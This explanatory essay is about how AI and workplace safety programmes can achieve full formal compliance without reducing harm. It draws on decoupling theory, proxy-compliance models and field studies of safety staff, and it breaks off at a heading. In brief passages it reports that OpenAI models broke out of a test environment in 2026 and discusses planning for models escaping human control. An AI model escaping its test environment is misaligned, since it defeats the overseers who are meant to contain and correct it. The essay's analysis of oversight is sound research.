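Clarke argues that the less anyone knows about controlling a danger, the more a plan serves to persuade. Some of these plans failed badly when an accident happened. He does not accuse the planners of lying, since many believe in their plans. Nor does he think that all plans are fantasies. Hurricane planners can learn from the last hurricane, and a plan that people have used and corrected many times may work well.

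The lender's committee might approve two plans that use the same template and look equally solid to a reader. One covers a leak of customer records, and the people who wrote it have studied hundreds of leaks. The other covers a hidden fault in the vendor's model that makes 40 lenders refuse credit to the same people at once. Nobody has ever managed such an event.

Frontier developers have to plan for dangers with even less precedent, such as a model that escapes human control. Clarke's theory gives a reason to distrust confident detail in those plans, but it doesn't imply that developers should stop writing them. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, so developers can now draw on at least one real case.

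### Full compliance without results

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguish two problems. In policy-practice decoupling, the more familiar one, an organization has a formal policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not produce the intended result. Stopping the lender's engineers from bypassing their committee with a quarterly summary would solve only the first problem.

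Suppose the lender replaces the committee with conscientious people, and the engineers now submit every change. The committee forbids them to give the model an applicant's race, and they all obey. But the model still receives home addresses, which are a good indicator of race in a segregated city. Before the rule, the model refused 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another group that was equally likely to repay. Under the rule, it refuses 29% and 20%. The committee accurately reports 100% compliance.

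Honesty and hard work do not fix this, because diligent staff only follow the rule more completely, and the rule itself is the problem. The committee gets little feedback that could reveal the mistake, because the lender learns whether its borrowers repay but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. Each person can also do a good job while nobody is responsible for asking whether the reviews help applicants. An investigator could find policy-practice decoupling by comparing the charter with the minutes, but finding means-ends decoupling requires an estimate of what would have happened without the reviews.

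Bromley and Powell think that means-ends decoupling has become the more common kind, partly because demands for accountability push organizations to do what their policies promise. They expect organizations that monitor activities with unclear effects to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their main goals. At the lender, the committee might add a subcommittee on data and rewrite its questionnaire every spring. Each change would look sensible, but after five years the lender might have a much larger program and the same gap in refusals.

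Fixing one kind of decoupling can even worsen the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues this about voluntary sustainability standards, such as those for timber, fish and coffee labels. In an opaque field, observers have trouble seeing what companies do, working out what causes what and measuring the results. This makes it easy to cheat, so the people who write the standards use concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. But the opacity usually reflects varied local conditions and complex causes, which uniform rules handle badly. Strict rules also leave companies less room to use their own judgment.

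Some of the studies Wijen cites on these standards found benefits, one found only modest benefits, and others found no effect or a negative relationship. These results fit the argument, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that some standards are good and some are bad. Wijen thinks standard-setters can reduce the conflict, but not remove it, by designing rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own, and writing separate standards for unusual settings.

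If the argument applies to AI, replacing "reasonable care" with a mandatory form of 40 questions could help inspectors catch any lender that skipped the form. But an engineer who noticed a strange pattern the questions didn't cover would get no credit for investigating it.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Bromley and Powell describe organizations in general, while Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply similar ideas to people whose job is safety. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work is the prevention of harm. Their model divides safety work into four kinds, and the lender's committee could do all four in a single month.

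| Kind of safety work | On a building site | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Social: expressing that safety matters | A meeting opens with a short talk about safety | The committee opens with the story of a rejected applicant |
| Demonstrated: showing outsiders that the company is safe | A crew writes down its risk check for an inspector | The committee publishes an annual report |
| Administrative: running the safety management system | Staff compile injury statistics | Staff update a register of AI models |
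| Physical: changing the conditions of the work | A fitter puts a guard on a saw | An engineer routes doubtful refusals to a human |

*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, explains that most safety work can prevent an injury only through a chain of steps. A training session has to change what workers know, the knowledge has to change what they do, and the new behavior has to make the job less dangerous. Any of these steps can fail. For example, Provan had come across a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product, which probably no one follows every time.

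Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior", though they do not mean that it is fake. The safety of work is extremely difficult to demonstrate, so companies show evidence of safety work instead. A company that could not convince others it was doing enough would have to stop its main business. Safety work also helps people inside the company make sense of an uncertain situation. Rae told the inspectors that he had never met anyone who seriously believed that a safety talk at the start of a meeting makes people safer. He thinks such talks exist to give everybody five minutes to put safety first before they spend the rest of the meeting trading it against other goals.

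Regulators contribute to displays of compliance for practical reasons. Provan and Rae give the example of road crews who maintain water systems. Even the crews' own company has to phone the supervisor to find out where they are, so an inspector never sees how they work when they aren't expecting a visit, whereas the documents are always available.

The word "primarily" is the most doubtful part of the claim because it compares how much safety work people do for show with how much they do to prevent harm, and many activities serve both purposes. For example, keeping a register of AI models is administrative work, but when a vendor announces a fault, the register is the quickest way to find out which products to switch off. Researchers who shadow safety professionals at work can judge the proportions better than anyone reasoning from theory.

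### Where the theories disagree

People often cite these theories together because each explains why a company might have an impressive committee that achieves little. However, they predict different outcomes if the lender's circumstances change.

Suppose journalists, judges and investors lose interest in AI ethics. If the lender formed the committee only to gain legitimacy or a legal defense, its work should gradually stop. Rae and Provan's model instead implies that some of its activities would continue, because the staff themselves need to feel that they take fairness seriously.

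If the legislature replaced "reasonable care" with a rule that refusal rates for equally creditworthy groups may differ by at most two percentage points, Edelman's theory predicts a large change, because the lender could no longer help to define compliance. Meyer and Rowan would also expect the committee to become more useful, since outsiders could now judge its results. On Wijen's argument, however, the lender might bring the refusal rates together but charge one group higher interest, which the limit would not cover.

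The theories also differ about inspection. Meyer and Rowan propose that organizations whose structures rest on such myths try to minimize inspection or turn it into a ceremony. Power describes organizations that prepare eagerly for it, so long as the inspector examines records. OpenAI has decided to let four outside organizations examine its models and safeguards from within. This fits neither pattern well, provided that those organizations can test what they like and publish unfavorable findings, but it would fit Power's if they mostly reviewed procedures.

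Only Clarke makes the outcome depend mainly on how well the hazard is understood. He would expect the same committee, with the same motives, to produce a usable plan for a data leak but a fantasy plan for a failure across 40 lenders.

A reader can turn each theory into a claim about the lender that evidence could contradict:

| Theory | Why the lender's program looks as it does | Evidence that would count against the theory |
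|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Respectable lenders have committees | Lenders form them only after seeing that they reduce unfair refusals |
| Edelman | A vague law left the lender to define compliance | Judges ignore committees and examine the loan decisions |
| Power | Auditors need a system they can check | Auditors regularly fail lenders that have perfect records and bad results |
| Clarke | The public wants a plan for an unfamiliar disaster | Plans for unfamiliar disasters work as well as plans for familiar ones |
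| Bromley and Powell | Outsiders insist that the lender carry out its policy | Lenders that follow their policies more closely reliably treat applicants better |
| Rae and Provan | The lender and its staff need to see safety being done | Staff drop activities once they learn that these do not prevent harm |

### Can a hollow committee become a real one?

A committee set up for appearances can later come to influence decisions. In a 2010 article, *From Ritual to Reality*, the sociologist András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal, rule-based system for allocating money. It did so largely for appearances, and its officials kept using their own discretion. But to make the system look credible, the agency hired people with the right training, and these newcomers believed in the system. As their numbers and influence grew, the agency began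 to follow the rules it had previously only pretended to follow.

The lender's committee could change in the same way. If the lender hires a statistician to make the committee look serious, the statistician may start asking for the refusal rates and, within a few years, may be running the lending department. The agency study covers one agency and one kind of policy, so it shows that a structure adopted for appearance can come to affect practice, but not how often this happens. It also addresses only policy-practice decoupling. The believers made the agency follow its budgeting rules, but this does not show whether the rules led to better spending.

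Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence produced by ceremony is "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to an organization's public image also work behind the scenes to make things go well. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

Outsiders can also use an empty promise against the company that made it. The US Federal Trade Commission treats broken privacy promises as deception. It accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy, obtained an order against the company in 2012, and in 2019 imposed a $5 billion penalty for violating it. But because a company that promises less gives the commission fewer grounds for a case, lawyers can advise their clients to write commitments too vague to enforce.

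Another criticism is that the theories can account for opposite outcomes. A skeptic can call the lender's committee a ceremony if it never blocks a model, and can say the lender sacrificed a minor product to look responsible if it does. To show means-ends decoupling, a theorist also has to know that a practice fails to achieve its goal, but the theory applies mainly where that is hard to know. Someone who calls a committee useless therefore needs evidence about its effects as much as a company that calls it effective.

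A practice that spread by imitation can still work. Hospitals copied hand-washing rules from one another, and hand-washing reduces infections. Meyer and Rowan suggested some good tests of their theory, such as whether banks would lend more to a firm that includes economic projections in its plans. That experiment would show whether the projections bring legitimacy, but it would not test their accuracy.

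The early theory did little to explain why companies under the same pressure behave differently, a question later researchers have taken up. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some never put the plan into practice. Others made planning a routine part of their work, though it did not always clearly serve their main goals. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, some decoupled deliberately, while in other cases the gap between policy and practice emerged unintentionally.

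The right fix for the lender's committee depends on the cause of the problem. If managers are using outsiders' ignorance to avoid costly changes, an outside inspection could help. If the engineers and the committee have incompatible schedules, a new schedule might do more good. The charter and the website would look the same in both cases. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly calls for research into what corporate social responsibility programs do for society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

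### The governance inversion hypothesis

All of these theories allow that a visible structure may achieve nothing. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and suggests that more AI regulation can leave a company with less control over its AI. Frimpong distinguishes governance formalization, meaning the committees, policies and roles that a company sets up, from governance control, its actual ability to change, stop or overrule an AI system. The hypothesis is that under some conditions regulation increases formalization and thereby reduces control. It consists of six propositions:

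1. Regulatory pressure adds formal structures and scatters the authority to make operational decisions.
2. It adds symbolic structures, such as advisory committees without a veto, faster than it improves control.
3. Reliance on outside AI suppliers leaves companies accountable for systems they do not control.
4. Layers of procedure make companies slower and less coherent when they need to intervene.
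5. Companies that add structures without concentrating authority are more likely to lose control in this way.
6. The effect is stronger where the AI is complex, dependence on suppliers is heavy and internal authority is weak.

Frimpong presents the propositions as exploratory and does not test them. Some would be hard to use as evidence for the main claim even if they were true. The third concerns buying AI from outside suppliers, which companies do with or without regulation. The fifth is nearly true by definition, because Frimpong largely defines inversion as having formal structures without real authority. A survey showing that many AI committees lack a veto would not show that regulation had weakened control, because the companies may have had even less control before.

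The fourth proposition is the most promising, and the lender example shows how it could work. Suppose a faulty version of the model wrongly refuses 40 people a day. Before the law, the lender launched four faulty versions a year, and the head of lending switched each one off within a day, so at most 160 people a year were wrongly refused. The new committee catches half of the faulty versions before launch. But switching off a model now requires agreement from the compliance department, the lawyers, the committee and the vendor, which takes nine days. The two faulty versions that still launch each year therefore run for nine days each and wrongly refuse 720 people in total.

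In this example the committee's reviews work, but the lender still does more harm than before. This result depends entirely on how long the lender takes to switch off a faulty model. If it took less than two days, the committee would reduce wrongful refusals, and if the head of lending kept the power to act alone, the committee would halve them. Frimpong recommends clear ownership, a concentrated veto and the authority to pause a system, and does not oppose regulation.

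Researchers could test this part of the hypothesis without waiting for accidents. Before and after a new law takes effect, they could report a staged fault to companies the law covers and to similar companies it does not, and time how long each takes to switch the system off. They would also need to count the faults that the new reviews catch before launch, because a slower shutdown alone would not show that the law had made anyone less safe.

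## Economic models of visible and hidden effort

Sociologists explain a hollow safety committee mainly by a company's need for legitimacy. Economists can reach a similar result from the simpler assumptions that people do more of what is rewarded and that nobody can reward work they cannot observe.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. Teachers who are paid according to their students' scores on a test of basic skills may put more effort into those skills but neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not measure. When two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one, the employer can protect the unmeasured task only by weakening the reward for the measured one.

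Suppose a safety engineer on a flat salary spends 20 hours a week writing documents for customers and 20 hours looking for faults in an AI model. The manager can count the documents but cannot tell how carefully the engineer looks for faults. The engineer is content with this split, and moving away from it has a personal cost, in dollars, of:

cost = x² + xy + y²

Here x and y are the extra hours of documentation and testing, respectively. The xy term means more time on one task makes additional time on the other more tiring. The manager now offers $15 for each hour of documentation beyond 20. The engineer maximizes 15x minus the cost, which requires 2x + y = 15 and x + 2y = 0. The solution is x = 10 and y = −5, or 30 hours of documentation and 15 of testing.

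The engineer works five hours more than before, and the manager sees 50% more documentation. But if an hour of documentation is worth $50 to the company and an hour of testing $200, each week the company gains $500 from the extra documentation and loses $1,000 from the reduced testing, before paying the $150 bonus. The engineer does half an hour less testing for each extra hour of documentation, so the bonus can only make sense if an hour of documentation is worth more than half as much as an hour of testing.

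Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who cares only about total hours. Any reward for the measured task then draws all of the worker's effort to it, so a flat wage is best if the unmeasured task is essential. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, even though delays are common. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily than homeowners can.

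Their remedy is to put the measurable tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. The company could hire someone else to write the documents and leave the engineer to test. Michael Power sees a separate unit for dealing with auditors as a possible sign of decoupling, but on this model it may protect the real work.

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested whether paying for quantity lowers quality, using 126 workers in five Chinese factories. They offered bonuses for quantity, worth about 40% of base pay, and hired inspectors to check quality in secret. Productivity rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Workers already on piece rates raised their output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects, so the trade-off came from those on flat hourly pay. Earlier studies had found weaker trade-offs or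 none, but in most of them the workers knew that managers could see the quality of their work.

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) studies harms that are rarer, and so harder to count, than a clock factory's defects. It follows US coal mines as they passed between private and publicly traded companies. When a mine came under public ownership, output per hour rose by 13.2%, and safety violations involving unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%. The effect was concentrated in years of falling coal prices, when managers had the most reason to show shareholders good results. This fits the multitask model, because shareholders can see output but not a slightly higher chance of an explosion. Comparing each mine with itself under different owners rules out many other explanations, but not all of them, because ownership did not change at random.

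Effort can also move back toward safety. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that in the second year after a mine disaster, productivity at mines in the same state fell by 11% and accident rates fell by 18% to 80%. The lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the safety gains, using standard estimates of the value of a life and the cost of injuries, so more safety effort is not always better for society, even when it reduces accidents.

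### When customers see only the signal

A company faces a similar choice when it wants customers to trust it. Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attribute responsible behavior to a mix of genuine concern, material gain and the wish for a good reputation. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, apply this work to AI and argue that when audiences judge a company only by its visible actions, those actions can crowd out effort that nobody sees.

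Suppose a safety certificate wins an AI vendor $2 million in contracts. A careful vendor can get certified for $500,000 because it already tests its product well. A careless vendor would have to rebuild its product, which would cost $3 million. Only the careful vendor gets certified, so customers can tell the two apart. Then a consultant starts selling ready-made documents that let the careless vendor pass for $1 million. Both vendors now get certified and customers can no longer tell them apart, but neither vendor can drop the certificate without looking worse than its rival.

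If the careful vendor spends another $1 million on testing that customers cannot see, it wins no additional contracts. It has a reason to spend the money only if it cares about the people its product might hurt or expects to pay for accidents.

### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson's model adds the possibility of paying for accidents. They call the result proxy compliance: a vendor meets the observable requirement while doing less to reduce harm than would be best for society. The vendor, the deployer and the regulator act in this order:

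1. The vendor chooses auditability, t, which is how easily others can gather evidence about its AI system, and mitigation, e, which is how much it reduces the risk of harm.
2. The deployer observes both choices and buys the system if t reaches a minimum set by procurement or certification rules. It then chooses how much to monitor the system, m.
3. Harm either happens or does not. If it does, the regulator can penalize the vendor only with usable evidence.

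With a baseline risk of θ, the probabilities of harm, q, and of evidence, p, are:

q = θ − e (but never below zero)

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

The constants α and β determine how much evidence auditability and monitoring produce. Each additional unit of either adds less than the one before, so evidence never becomes certain. The payoff of a vendor that makes the sale is:

B − ½kₜt² − ½kₑe² − λF × q × (p + Δ)

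B is the benefit of the sale. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, which rise at increasing rates set by kₜ and kₑ. The last term is the expected penalty, where λF is its size and Δ is the added exposure from independent auditors whom the vendor cannot keep out.

The deployer is also harmed, but it can recover part of its loss if it has evidence. Switching costs, s, divide the recoverable part by 1 + s, since a customer that cannot easily leave has little leverage. A locked-in deployer therefore gains less from monitoring and does less of it.

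The vendor sets auditability exactly at the procurement floor, because it would lose the sale with less, and more would cost money and produce more evidence against it without winning more business. When auditability rises, the deployer monitors slightly less, but not by enough to cancel the increase in evidence. With the numbers in Burnat and Davidson's example, high switching costs and fixed mitigation, raising auditability from the floor of 0.2 to 0.3 would cost the vendor 0.025 directly and another 0.027 in expected penalties.

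The model describes a deployer that follows a checklist, buying on auditability alone even though it can see how much the vendor mitigates. The results depend heavily on this assumption, because if the deployer also refused to buy a dangerous system, the vendor would have a reason to mitigate even without penalties.

### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson vary switching costs and independent audit, and set the baseline risk at 0.6, the floor at 0.2 and all other constants at 1. Harm counts as a loss of 1, so expected harm equals the probability of harm. Removing the whole risk is best for society, because the last unit of mitigation costs 0.6 and prevents harm worth 1.

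The vendor keeps mitigating until the next unit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties. With these constants, the next unit costs e, so the vendor stops where:

e = p + (1 − p) × m ÷ (1 + m) + Δ

The p is there because preventing a harm saves the vendor a penalty only if someone could have proved that harm. The middle term arises because a safer system leads the deployer to monitor less, which makes the remaining harm harder to prove. The deployer, for its part, chooses m = q × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + s). Solving the two equations together gives these results:

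| | High switching costs, no independent audit | Lower switching costs, no independent audit | Lower switching costs, independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs, s | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent audit, Δ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring, m | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability of evidence, p | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Mitigation, e | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Expected harm, q | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 |

When switching costs are high, the deployer can recover at most a tenth of its loss, so it hardly monitors. The vendor leaves most of the risk in place because it can expect a penalty for only about one harm in five. The penalty is large enough, since it equals the full harm, but the regulator seldom has the evidence to impose it.

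Lower switching costs let the deployer recover up to half its loss. It then monitors more than three times as much, the vendor responds with more mitigation, and expected harm falls by about 27%. This approach soon reaches its limit, however. Even if switching were free, expected harm would still be 0.21 under the same equations.

An independent audit adds 1 to the vendor's exposure. Each unit of mitigation now saves at least 1.18 in penalties and never costs more than 0.6, so the vendor removes the whole risk. The deployer then stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find. An outsider who judged safety by the deployer's monitoring would see almost no monitoring in both the worst case and the best case.

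Eliminating harm does not require lower switching costs. An independent audit of 0.42 would eliminate it at any level of switching costs, and Burnat and Davidson's example uses more than twice that. The vendor's total costs rise from 0.12 with high switching costs and no audit to 0.20 with the reforms. The vendor leaves the market if the sale is worth less than 0.20 to it.

In the example, visible requirements also reduce harm more than the phrase "proxy compliance" suggests. If the regulator doubled the floor to 0.4 and left switching costs high, expected harm would fall from 0.37 to 0.25, slightly lower than lowering switching costs achieves. But a visible requirement helps here only through the evidence it produces, so expected harm would be 0.51 if the vendor could meet the floor with documents that gave nobody any evidence (α = 0).

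Burnat and Davidson describe the example as "illustrative rather than calibrated". It shows that full compliance and weak mitigation can coexist when everyone acts rationally, but it contains no measurements, so it can't show how often this happens. They point to a study that found AI companies had only partly kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Disorganized companies could produce the same pattern without any strategy. Burnat and Davidson suggest better tests, such as checking whether deployers monitor more and vendors fix more after a rule makes switching easier.

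### Four ways to make the vendor do more

Burnat and Davidson compare four policies that raise mitigation, including portability, which lets a deployer take its data, prompts and tools to another vendor.

| Policy | How it changes the vendor's incentive | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit rights | Exposes the vendor to evidence it cannot block | Auditors who find the problem and publish or report it |
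| Portability | Makes the deployer's monitoring more worthwhile | A deployer able to detect harm |
| Incident reporting | Adds a penalty when an incident reaches the regulator | Someone who notices the incident and reports it usefully |
| Liability for outcomes | Makes the vendor pay whenever harm happens | In the model, only the harm itself |

Only liability for outcomes works without detection, and only because Burnat and Davidson define it that way. They note that no current European law quite matches their definition. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If a biased model refuses someone a loan, that person may never learn of the bias.

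In Burnat and Davidson's model, audits, incident reports and liability all add to the same side of the vendor's equation, and in the worked example 0.42 of any one of them would eliminate harm. The model therefore does not establish their claim that audit rights are the strongest single lever. The ranking depends on which measure is cheapest to provide and hardest to evade, and the model covers neither. Audits can be evaded. Burnat and Davidson warn that a captured auditor adds little to Δ, and an experiment in India found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them.

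Portability is the weakest of the four in the example, but it would do more where deployers stand to lose a lot and have good monitoring tools. It also adds monitoring costs, because it works by making the deployer monitor more. The other three reduce the remaining harm, which leads the deployer to monitor less.

### Changing the assumptions

Burnat and Davidson take the procurement floor as given and find that raising it always increases mitigation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a floor can reduce safety if it applies only to the deployer. In its model, the vendor and the deployer can both improve the system, the vendor acts first, and customers pay more for a safer product.

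Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which the vendor and the deployer split equally, and each company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2, and earns a profit of $3 million. If a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to have at least 1.6 units, the vendor can choose to add none, because the law obliges the deployer to make up the difference. The vendor's profit then rises to $3.2 million, the deployer's falls to $640,000, and customers get a less safe product, with 1.6 units instead of 2.

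If the regulator instead requires 1.2 units from the vendor and 2.3 in the finished product, safety rises and the two companies' profits increase to $3.16 million and $3.39 million. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, and the two minimums commit both to doing more of it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find this backfiring in a model with several competing deployers, so whether it happens depends on how the industry works. In Tsoy's model, the vendor has a reason to invest in safety even without a penalty, because the deployers bear the cost of accidents and will pay higher fees for safer AI. The vendor may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over those fees and keeps only part of the value it creates. If it keeps 40%, it stops once the next dollar it spends would bring the deployers less than $2.50. Competition pushes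 the deployers to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

Tsoy mainly analyzes a single vendor, as do Burnat and Davidson. With several vendors, a deployer could switch, and a vendor might want a reputation for safety. But Bénabou and Tirole find in *Bonus Culture* that competition between companies for talented staff can drive up performance pay, which draws effort away from risk management.

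A more serious problem with applying Burnat and Davidson's model to AI is that it assumes everyone knows the baseline risk. If everyone believes the risk is 0.3 when it is really 0.6, the vendor stops at a mitigation of 0.3 even with an independent audit, because it thinks it has removed the whole risk. The deployer agrees and stops monitoring, but the true expected harm is still 0.3. This is plausible, since OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped its test environment.

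The vendor in the model also cares only about money. A vendor that cared about the harm itself would mitigate more, just as it would if it were liable for outcomes. In the worked example, a vendor that weighted the harm 42% as heavily as society does would remove all of the risk without any independent audit.

Gilje and Wittry found signs that such concern exists. The changes that came with public ownership appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, where private owners and managers are more likely to know the miners. When the government moved its inspection offices farther away, violations rose at publicly owned mines but not at private ones. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers also do some unrewarded work because they like it, which is why a flat wage can be best. Such concern makes the models' predictions too pessimistic for some companies, but outsiders can hardly tell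 which ones.

Penalties are also limited by what the vendor is worth. If an AI system could cause $100 billion of harm and its vendor is worth $10 billion, the vendor can lose at most a tenth of what society loses. In the worked example, the vendor would then choose a mitigation of only 0.1, leaving expected harm at 0.5, even if someone were certain to prove every harm. Better audits, fuller incident reports and stricter liability would not help, because the vendor has nothing more to lose. A regulator could instead require enough mitigation before release, but only if it can measure mitigation.

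## Interviews and observation inside safety teams

Economic models predict that safety staff will neglect work nobody can count, but only observation can show whether real staff do. In *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, from Safety Labs by Slice, David Provan recalls that he had worked in safety for 15 years when cost pressures forced a restructuring that would cut more than half of his team. He had to ask what a safety team contributes to a company, found little research on the question, and began a doctorate on it.

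### Following safety professionals at work

In the central study, *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), Provan, Rae and Dekker interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months. An embedded researcher also spent more than 240 hours observing. The researchers wanted to know what had prompted each task and what the person hoped to achieve, and they sorted the tasks into the four kinds of safety work: social, demonstrated, administrative and physical.

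The professionals concentrated on the first three kinds. They often could not say what a task was for, and the study reports an absence of work aimed at reducing risks to workers. Provan was looking for answers such as "this crew has this problem, and what I'm doing will make it less likely to hurt them". He later said it was "scary" how little of this he saw.

The professionals had difficulty making physical changes, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Provan's account of who decides what in a company suggests why. A safety professional can usually decide which training people need or how to classify an incident, but other managers choose the equipment and contractors, design the work site and decide how many people work each shift. A safety professional who wants a safer machine therefore has to persuade someone with a budget and a deadline, but needs much less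 help to introduce a new training course.

Safety staff are seldom present when people do dangerous work. Provan estimates that companies in hazardous industries employ one safety professional for every 100 to 500 other staff. Physical safeguards, such as a guard on a saw, protect workers even when no safety professional is there.

Twelve people are a small sample, and Rae and Provan devised the four categories themselves, so they may have been inclined to see the imbalance their theory predicts. The categories can also hide useful work. An adviser's phone call to a supervisor about a faulty crane may save a life, even though the call itself changes nothing physical.

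Larger studies suggest that the 12 were not unusual. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) cites a questionnaire answered by 5,495 safety practitioners in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60% of them checked compliance, wrote procedures, investigated accidents and audited behavior. Most also carried out physical inspections and risk assessments, which can lead to physical changes. *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals*, a literature review by the Safety and Health Innovation Network (2026), describes research in which managers regularly asked safety staff about technical details but rarely consulted them before buying machinery.

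None of this shows whether the 12 professionals prevented any injuries. *Safety II professionals* concludes that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals make their organizations safer. They could still be preventing many accidents, since that conclusion is about the state of the research.

### What an employer notices

Interviews are better at showing how visible work displaces other work. A senior safety professional told Provan that the most valuable part of the job was having about 20 conversations a week, which passed information between departments and caught problems early. The company could not see these conversations, but it complained when a report due on Wednesday arrived on Thursday. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the professional will have fewer of these conversations in order to finish reports on time.

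Provan advises safety staff to start each week with half their time free to walk around, talk to people and follow up on small signs of trouble. Most reply that this is a "pipe dream" because meetings already fill their 40 hours. Staff accounts of which hours are valuable may be wrong, because people tend to think well of the parts of their job they enjoy and nobody has counted the accidents that these conversations prevented.

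Still, the staff do not seem to mistake paperwork for safety. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), an earlier interview study at an energy company, found that safety professionals held contradictory views of their role. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's review, these professionals considered safety bureaucracy important and spent much of their time maintaining it, but also believed it could distract from operational safety. Telling them that documents are not the same as safety would therefore change little.

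Safety professionals' dependence on goodwill can also affect the controls themselves. Provan describes a project that has met nine of the ten criteria for approval. If the unmet criterion poses only a minor risk and a delay would ruin the budget, he would let the project through, partly because being flexible gives the safety professional more influence later. That may be sensible in each case, but an outsider who sees only the approval cannot tell whether the project met all ten criteria. A professional who needs to stay on good terms with managers also has a reason to call a risk minor.

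### Safety clutter

Some visible safety work continues for years after people have stopped believing in it. In a 2018 article, Rae and colleagues called this "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that an organization maintains in the name of safety but that do not make its operational work safer. They identified three ways it grows: organizations duplicate a task, extend a rule to people who do not face the hazard, or specify a simple precaution in far too much detail. Clutter accumulates because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. Accidents and regulators' demands often lead to new procedures, but few events lead anyone to check whether an old one still helps.

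Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, collected examples from Australian construction. They interviewed 18 people for 60 to 90 minutes each, half of them from contractors and the rest from clients, regulators, unions, an employer association and a consultancy. An employer representative described one case of duplication. The written plans for hazardous tasks had grown to 60 to 90 pages and nobody read them, so companies kept the plans but added a short card on which workers assess the hazards just before they start.

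In another case, a company installed trackers that showed where its vehicles were at all times, but drivers still had to fill in a form describing their journey. One contractor had four or five external auditors a year and kept rewriting its safety system because the auditors disagreed about what should be in it. Rae described a third example on The Safety of Work, the podcast he hosts with Provan. A manager came to inspect how well a work site controlled hazards, but the site had no suitable hazard that day, so the workers had to create one for the manager to check.

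Contractors have an interest in calling requirements useless, and construction companies helped pay for the study by Lim and colleagues. But a union representative also complained about 32-page plans, and a regulator said people treated safety as a box to tick. Both have less to gain from weaker rules than contractors do, so their agreement makes the complaint more credible.

Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, also watched people at work. They held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 experienced construction safety practitioners. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 American job sites, following crews through whole shifts and talking to 26 supervisors, safety staff and workers. People in a pilot had struggled to describe clutter in the abstract, so the researcher asked participants who required the task they were doing at the time, how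 long it took and which parts seemed unconnected to the danger.

Raheemy and colleagues conclude that clutter is usually waste within an activity, not the whole activity. A morning safety briefing might be useful when it covers that day's lifting work and clutter when it repeats last week's slides. They call this conditional clutter and divide it into excessive, irrelevant and inaccessible kinds. They reserve "pure clutter" for effort that has little value however well people carry it out. A company should therefore redesign activities with conditional clutter, such as the briefing, and drop pure clutter, such as the journey form.

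However, people can misjudge what is useless. Suppose a check prevents one fatal accident in every 10,000 shifts. Someone who works 250 shifts a year would see it help about once in 40 years, and would reasonably tell a researcher that it wastes time. At 15 minutes a shift, the check takes 2,500 hours of work per death prevented. At $60 an hour, that is $150,000, less than a fifth of Stewart and Mueller's estimate for hardened cockpit doors.

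Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when organizations remove practices that look like clutter. Raheemy and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to show that clutter causes serious injuries. The link is plausible, since workers who fill in duplicate forms have less time to plan a dangerous lift. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, adds that clutter can increase risk by giving workers a negative attitude to safety in general. But when a company removes a form, the time saved goes to whatever its managers value next, which may be production.

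### AI ethics staff in 2022

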